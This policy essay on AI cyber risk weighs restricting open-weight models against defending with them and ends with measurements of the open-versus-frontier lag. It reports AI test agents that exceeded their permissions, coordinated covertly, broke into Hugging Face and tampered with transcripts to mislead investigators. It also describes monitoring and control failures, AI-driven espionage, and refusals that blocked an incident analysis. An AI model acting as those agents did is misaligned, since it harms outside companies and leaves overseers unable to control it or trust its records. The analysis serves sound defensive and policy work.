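An outsider can misuse a frontier system without stealing it, by tricking it through an ordinary account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. It had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the AI did 80–90% of the work of breaking in. The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* adds that the attackers gained confirmed access to high-value targets, though this is a secondary account.

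The campaign counts against Saxe's argument that attackers will prefer a weaker model nobody monitors, since these attackers evidently thought Claude was worth the risk. But it also supports part of his argument, because Anthropic was watching, noticed them and could stop them. Anthropic was defending its own service, though, and any targets the attackers reached before it cut them off had to face a leading closed model with whatever defences they had.

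A supporter of the floor view could treat the group as one of the few capable states that the argument already sets aside. That position is harder to defend if many groups can do the same. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malicious software, also indexes Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 and lists more than 30 group labels with it. The labels don't show how skilled those groups were or whether they achieved anything, but they suggest that closed models still attract people who want to misuse them.

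Theft would be worse, because a thief with a copy of the weights would have the model's full capability without the developer's controls, and the lag for the thief's victims would be zero. The evidence that theft is likely is indirect. A group had already reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, but using a model through someone else's access is different from having a copy. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) recounts how in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files and, five days later, the source code of Claude Code. Neither leak would let anyone run Claude on their own machines. The leaks show that a leading developer can lose control of valuable files by mistake, but its protections for the weights may be much stronger.

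### The owner

The danger that a developer abuses its own model is the hardest to support with evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all lost control of agents they were testing, but none of them deliberately directed an agent to attack a real company. The argument therefore depends on what a developer could do with its model if it wanted to.

The July incidents give some idea of what the owner of a frontier model could do with it. OpenAI could start tens of thousands of agents for a routine test, with their filters off, using a model that outsiders didn't know about. Agents broke into a well-known technology company even though nobody had told them to cooperate. An owner who gave them a common goal could presumably do more, and could turn off the safeguards that hinder ordinary criminals.

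A guardian at the floor would struggle against such an owner. One that rents the owner's best model would do little better, because the owner can see its requests and cut off its access. This danger is a reason to want several competing developers, or strong open-weight models, as well as better defences, but it isn't evidence that owners are likely to abuse their models.

### How the floor view replies

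The simplest reply is that the floor view was never meant to cover all this. Toner excluded AI takeover, and the numbered argument in the previous section was about people who want to do harm. The reply is partly fair, but it doesn't cover the espionage campaign, which was misuse. It also doesn't help defenders much, because they cannot choose their attackers. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one. "Stay ahead of the floor" may be good advice about the most common kind of attack, but a company can't use it to work out how much protection it needs overall.

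A better reply is that frontier systems are few, and someone can inspect them and turn them off. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the security alert. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model by July 25, and later delayed other training. Nobody could do that to every copy of a downloaded model. Investigators could also read records of the agents' actions and their written reasoning, which would have been much harder if a criminal had run the agents in private.

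However, this control did not prevent the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the software service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. The people leading the response had not understood that the agents were cooperating.

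The attack began on July 11, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with it until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running. Anthropic's first incident dated from April, and the company discovered it only in late July. AISI found its problem quickly, but through general security monitoring, not because anyone was watching the test.

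These failures are partly correctable. AISI is adding live monitoring of its tests and tighter limits on internet access, and OpenAI is building more isolated environments. A few companies can make such changes faster than thousands of hospitals can replace their software. But the changes have to keep up with models that are getting better at finding ways around them.

Outside inspection has its own limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could not query the research model. Their agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run a different command. The tampering that the investigators found consisted of small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

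There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. The model came from the same company and had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Even so, they thought the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had. If frontier systems produce records on this scale, people will need AI to inspect those records, and they can rely on the inspection only as far as they can trust that AI.

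### What GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face

Supporters of the floor view have one real case in which a defender, Hugging Face, used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, against a frontier attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used the model "to detect the attack and understand its scope", but the company's own account supports only the claim that it used the model to understand the scope. GLM-5.2 is also large, with 744 billion parameters according to Forkast, and had been public for only about a month.

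Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the attack with a system that uses language models to search security data for suspicious signals. It does not name those models. Staff used GLM-5.2 later, to work out what the attacker had done. They had first tried to analyse a log of over 17,000 of the attacker's actions with frontier models from commercial providers. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

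The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also let them avoid sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face does not credit the model with stopping the attack. It separately lists the steps it took to do that, which were closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. In a later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says its staff retrieved some of the attacker's logs while they were already working to stop the intrusion. So at least part of the analysis came after the defence had begun.

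The case does show that a weaker model can be useful against the work of a stronger one. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the OpenAI research model, although outsiders cannot measure the difference. Reading a record of an attack is easier than carrying one out, and Hugging Face had the log, knew its own systems and had staff who could check the results. For this kind of work, the margin *m* may well be negative. But only the company that used GLM-5.2 has reported how well it performed, and the investigators' trouble with Sol is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy of GLM-5.2's analysis.

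The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence that a guardian can keep a stronger system out. The agents had been inside for most of a weekend by the time Hugging Face was analysing the log. The attack also died down partly for reasons unrelated to the defence. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of July 12 many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's later report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker that wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom might have done so before anyone opened the log.

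GLM-5.2 was also not Hugging Face's first choice. The company would apparently have used the commercial models if they had accepted the log, and frontier AI would then have been defending against frontier AI. The deciding factor was whether a model would do the job at all. This supports keeping an open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face advises, but a developer of closed models could meet much of the same need by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

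Simpler defences worked in some of the other incidents. A human maintainer rejected Mythos 5's malicious code in the AISI test. The public software registry's automatic checks removed the package Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's test, but only after about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, whose scanner had installed it to check for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

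## Stopping the spread, or defending with open models

Hugging Face could study the July attack with GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had put the model's weights online, where any criminal could download them too. Some people accept that widely available AI is the main danger but don't want to rely on a lead of a few months. Advocates of restriction want to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available at all, while advocates of open defence expect attackers to get capable models whatever governments do and want every defender to have them as well.

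In the notation used earlier, defenders who rely on a lead need D, the time to put a defence in place, to be shorter than the lag L. Restriction tries to make L much longer. Open defence gives both sides the same model, so it works only if defenders can win without better AI than the attackers, which means the margin *m* must be zero or negative.

### Keeping the floor low

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want the major powers to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as those powers have tried to do with uranium and nerve agents.

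Under their test for whether a technology should spread, everyone should have it if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, restriction is debatable when the harm from an attack would stay local, and necessary when the harm could be catastrophic.

They think AI for biological weapons and infrastructure attacks fails this test. An engineered virus would spread while researchers were looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. A web browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but the software in a power station or waterworks can go years or even decades without one. Some of these systems cannot stop running long enough to install an update, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. If D is ten years, a six-month lead is almost useless.

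Good defences may not be enough if many groups can attempt a mass attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If *n* groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about 10% for ten groups and 63% for a hundred. A bank can tolerate 1% of frauds succeeding, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions. Restricting access to models reduces the number of groups that can try, so it can be valuable even if some still get access.

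Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three kinds of control. One is compute security, which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit sites to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can time signals from several landmarks to calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually accurate enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if someone had taken it across a border without permission. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster.

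The American government has taken a step towards stopping the spread. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle. They don't call for protection against the best intelligence services, because that could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They think publishing dangerous weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a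 biological weapon. So they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Their third kind of control, AI security, covers the safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous new user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause serious harm. Some systems' safeguards had withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded, but such safeguards protect only closed models.

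### Whether control can last

Toner objects that controls on a given capability have to cover more people every year as that capability gets cheaper. GLM-5.2, for example, runs on eight data-centre chips, so a government trying to prevent its misuse through chip controls would have to track very small groups of chips. Responding to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear programmes easier to inspect.

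Hendrycks and his co-authors could best reply that small groups mostly cannot train a powerful model themselves, so they depend on someone else to publish one. Governments can therefore concentrate on the few developers able to train such models, and act before the weights are public. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Imperfect controls would also help. In the invented example, keeping the model from 90 of the 100 groups reduces the chance of a successful attack from 63% to about 10%.

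This is a good reply while training a dangerous model remains expensive. As it gets cheaper, many more developers will be able to do it, and governments would again have to watch almost everyone. Restriction is therefore probably a way to gain time, perhaps much more than the present lag provides, and somebody still has to use that time to build defences.

It also needs China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals have cooperated on dangerous materials out of self-preservation, as when the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Chan suggests that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines, so that terrorists cannot turn to models from the less strict country. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same exchange, supports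 cooperation on specific dangers, such as AI help with pathogens, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. An agreement about expert virologist models therefore looks more achievable than one about open weights in general.

### When extraordinary measures are justified

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, accept that people will misuse AI but doubt that nonproliferation is a good answer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary:

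- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. A precautionary restriction is also harder to justify if a less restrictive alternative would work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary pre-release tests fairly mild and call export controls on chips modest. They are much more worried about requiring a licence to publish a model's weights, and they ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

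The proposed ban on publishing expert virologist models is a partial answer to that question. It would be precautionary and would restrict developers instead of terrorists. But if governments negotiated it as a treaty and legislatures approved it, it would not bypass normal lawmaking. By this test, the ban would need strong evidence, though less than if it were imposed by emergency order.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that any such line would move as models improved, and give examples of governments overreaching. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted encryption software, which now protects online banking, until courts and officials undid the restrictions. These examples are good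 reasons for caution about broad bans, but they are less helpful for deciding about pathogens, because a bomb recipe cannot start a pandemic.

Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. They point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws better than unaided people, and that anyone could download many of these tools. Defenders had deeper access to their own systems and benefited most. This is evidence against the claim that attackers have the advantage, at least for software that somebody maintains.

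But they concede that 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, before defences caught up, and that hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also admit that the American government is bad at the slow work across many agencies that resilience requires. This makes restriction tempting, because a president can impose it alone. They worry that the country would then neglect its other defences, and that one breakthrough that made training much cheaper would leave everybody exposed.

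### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers can also choose to delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company used the time to test and strengthen safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or altered the model after release.

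Two weeks gives defenders very little time. Under Commey's formula from earlier, defenders succeed only if they finish installation before the window closes and before an adversary gets the capability some other way. Their chance was 52% with a six-month window, assuming installation takes six months on average and the adversary takes a little over a year. With a two-week window and the same assumptions, it is about 7%. That figure may be too low, because Z.ai could have reported some flaws before the delay began, and an urgent repair to one program may take much less than six months. The flaw reports probably did more good than the extra safeguards, which users can often remove.

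Other Chinese developers went further that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reducing a model's abilities could work for longer than teaching it to refuse, because a user who removes a refusal gets the ability back at once, while restoring a missing ability takes new training. These decisions were also less voluntary than Z.ai's delay, because the Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI technology that could attack critical infrastructure.

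### What governments have decided

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that allows the government to examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews. Citing unnamed people quoted in the American press, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says the companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models would be exempt, though the government might review them later if they improved sharply. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The details are hard to check because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

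The exemption makes sense only while American open-weight models remain well behind the closed ones. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens beforehand.

The government has also held back from acting against Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, says officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, but had not restricted the companies that make it. Some of the pressure for restriction may be commercial. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites an unnamed source close to the administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is only one source, but those companies would benefit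 if their cheaper competitors disappeared.

China's proposal, published on October 16, looks stricter. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. However, the controls would not cover AI technology that is already public, and a developer publishing a model's weights might get "automatic authorization". *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". If that is how it works, the government would know about each release but would rarely stop one.

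Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. Another law firm's analysis, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), stresses that registration is different from a licence and that the easier route for open models is not yet final. The rest was still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

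Neither government has adopted a general ban on publishing weights. In July, Uren suspected that the golden age of capable open-weight models was ending, partly because he expected both governments to restrict them. Alibaba's decision to withhold the Qwen weights suggests that a government can reduce open releases just by signalling that it might act.

### Strong models for every defender

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued against a ban in his newsletter, Interconnects, in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He did not want open models to match the frontier, and called a lag of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" because it gave people time to watch new capabilities while a useful open ecosystem survived.

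Lambert mainly argued that an attacker needs more than a model's weights, because somebody also has to build the software that lets the model use tools and pay for the chips to run it. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size might need around 100 data-centre chips, costing about $10,000 a day. The best attackers would get better tools, without every teenager becoming dangerous.

He warned readers not to treat his figures as fact. They may overstate the barrier, because an attacker may not need a model as large as Mythos, or a whole day. GLM-5.2 is weaker, but it runs on eight chips, and AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with it at $46.

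His other arguments do not depend on the price. He thought it untenable for the world to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that open models near the same level would help outsiders assess the danger. He also thought that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would build them and gain the influence they bring. A July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, takes its title from the same concern about national position. Businesses also want open models because they are cheap. In December the Business Software Alliance cited lower costs when it asked lawmakers to preserve access to them, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

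Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes the case for open defence more directly. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable AI and will ignore any regulation, so what matters is whether defenders have it too. He argues that restrictions will at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders weaker than them. He also wants defenders to have many different models, which they can adapt with their own private knowledge.

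Williamson leans too heavily on the Hugging Face case. He writes that the open model succeeded in "defusing the danger", whereas Hugging Face said only that GLM-5.2 helped it understand the attack. He also gives too little weight to delay, since even a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital about to replace its old software.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, published by Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say that society should promote defenders' access to AI as well as manage it, without publishing dangerous model weights. Anthropic chose a small group of partners and OpenAI offers access in tiers, but neither has a concrete plan for hospitals, water companies and ports. Such organisations could once get by with poor security because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all, but cheap AI attackers could quickly change that.

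They want governments to lead the effort, beginning by deciding whom to help first. Governments could start with security and cloud companies, whose tools already reach many customers, or with services such as water and electricity, where a failure would do the most damage. Developers and engineers would then turn the models into tools that an ordinary hospital can use. An American health research agency is already spending over $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one of its teams is building replicas of hospital networks to test them on. Governments could also pay for engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own.

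Ee and Kraprayoon compare restrictions on access to a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people had not taken them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. The comparison is a warning to advocates of restriction, but it also counts against the idea that open weights are enough, because a hospital that downloads a model is no safer if it has nobody to run it.

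### The attacker's copy

One objection to defending with open models is that attackers get the same models and can remove their safeguards. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who say hackers used an open DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. That evidence doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without AI, or how many other attacks defenders stopped with the same model.

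Whether open release helps overall depends on *m*, and the answer probably differs between fields. The maintainers of a popular browser know their code, have staff and can quickly send most users a fix. They may do well even when attackers have an equally good model, while a waterworks with twenty-year-old software probably will not. In biology, an open model could help someone make a pathogen long before it helped anyone make and distribute a vaccine.

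Supporters of open defence reply that most defenders never get into the vetted programmes. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos were mostly large American companies, and even a company as well known as Hugging Face could not get commercial models to analyse the July attack. A small company in Kenya or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no realistic alternative to an open-weight model.

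This is a strong argument against vetted programmes as they have worked so far. It would be weaker against a programme that admitted thousands of organisations, or one that reached them through the security companies they already use. Developers could also publish models that are useful to defenders but well short of the most dangerous capabilities. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, and in return get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The think tank admits that few models would be both safe enough to publish and good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

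Defenders who use Chinese models today also take on security risks. Independent tests found these models far easier to hijack than American ones, and several of the models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A hospital that connects such a model to its network may give attackers a new way in.

### What would change their minds

Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread if it favoured defenders, so evidence that defenders have the advantage should change their minds. Their case about infrastructure would weaken if power and water companies began to install fixes within weeks. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find the gaps in existing protections. If capable teams with unrestricted models kept failing because they could not get the materials or master the laboratory work, there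 would be less reason to ban the models. Restriction would also achieve much less if small groups could train dangerous models themselves.

In April, Lambert asked whether open models were really keeping up in computer security with a lag of six to nine months, and how much Mythos and Project Glasswing had improved defences. If open models were keeping up and the defensive benefit was small, he was willing to consider closer monitoring of specific capabilities, and regulation if necessary. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, so his first condition looks close to met. The evidence on the second is mixed, since Glasswing's partners disclosed many more flaws but few of the flaws Mythos reported had been repaired by late May. Lambert published a reassessment in October.

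The Chinese developers' retreat tests Williamson's claim that restrictions achieve little more than delay. If criminals who relied on Qwen switch to an older model or another company's and attack as successfully as before, he will have a good case. If attacks become less effective as developers withhold weights and remove hacking skills, supporters of open defence should accept that restriction can protect people who would never run a model of their own.

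## How far the floor lies behind the frontier

Everyone in this dispute relies on some estimate of the lag. Measurements from 2026 range from about two months to more than seven, mainly because people tested different skills in different ways.

### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He used the Progress Index, where the company Artificial Analysis scores models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4.

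By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because the best model anyone could download was still Kimi, which matched a closed model from the beginning of September. The closed frontier had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The current lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If new open models come out 100 days apart and each starts 64 days behind, the current lag climbs from 64 days to 164 before each drop, and averages 114.

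The current lag is the right figure for comparing what attackers and defenders can use today, but it doesn't measure how long a particular capability took to reach the floor. The lag at release can mislead here, because it applies only to the new model's highest level of capability. Kimi also brought lower levels to the floor. Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 323 on June 9, and Kimi passed that score 148 days later. If no other open-weight model reached that score in between, defenders had 148 days to prepare for a capability at level 323, but only 64 days for one at level 337.

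Raschka also measured Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. It scored 323 and was 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon released it on December 1. An attacker can choose Kimi, the Chinese model, so Kimi sets the floor. But a defender whose rules allow only American open-weight models has to use one about three months behind the attacker's.

### Tests of hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI published its most detailed comparison of open and closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it thought were most likely to be the best open-weight models at computer security.

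One part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

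The other part was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

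AISI's headline figure, a lag of four to seven months, comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two parts. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so real costs may differ.

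AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It puts less weight on the simulated networks than on the narrow tasks because there are fewer networks. When a model stalled on a network, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will catch up on the same schedule to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

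AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model similar to Opus 4.6, released in February, in hacking skills and to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability. That makes the lag about four months for hacking and about six months overall.

To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrows a method that psychologists use for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

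1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI then scales the scores so that a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. A closed model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10 and solves about 9% of them.

Later in July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

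The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They did not convert the results into a gap in months.

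### Tests of general ability

Epoch AI's four-month estimate covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

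Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 153.7. If the two-point difference is noise, Kimi had caught up with a model about four months old. If it is real, the lag was longer, because Kimi has to be compared with an older, weaker model.

The gap in points suggests that the stricter figure is closer to the truth. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, about twice the lag that Epoch's generous rule produces.

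In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure of four months does not show that the lag grew, because it is well inside that interval and Epoch had changed its method. The earlier analysis compared the dates on which open and closed models reached the same score. The later one averaged the lag over days, so it also counted the time between open releases, when the lag was growing.

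The browser maker Mozilla measured the lag using METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data up to September 2026 and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its own report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's.

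Harder tests produced a much larger gap in October. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index, which is separate from the Progress Index, so that 60% of the score came from private questions or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, says that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. That figure understated how far the floor lay behind, because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best models that people could already download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

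The table puts these results together. CAISI gave the comparison models but not the lags in months, which come from the release dates.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months behind |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months behind |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 5 months behind |
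| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | More than 7 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests | About 4 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months behind |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average; leaders 28.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months behind |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months behind; 6 under a stricter rule |
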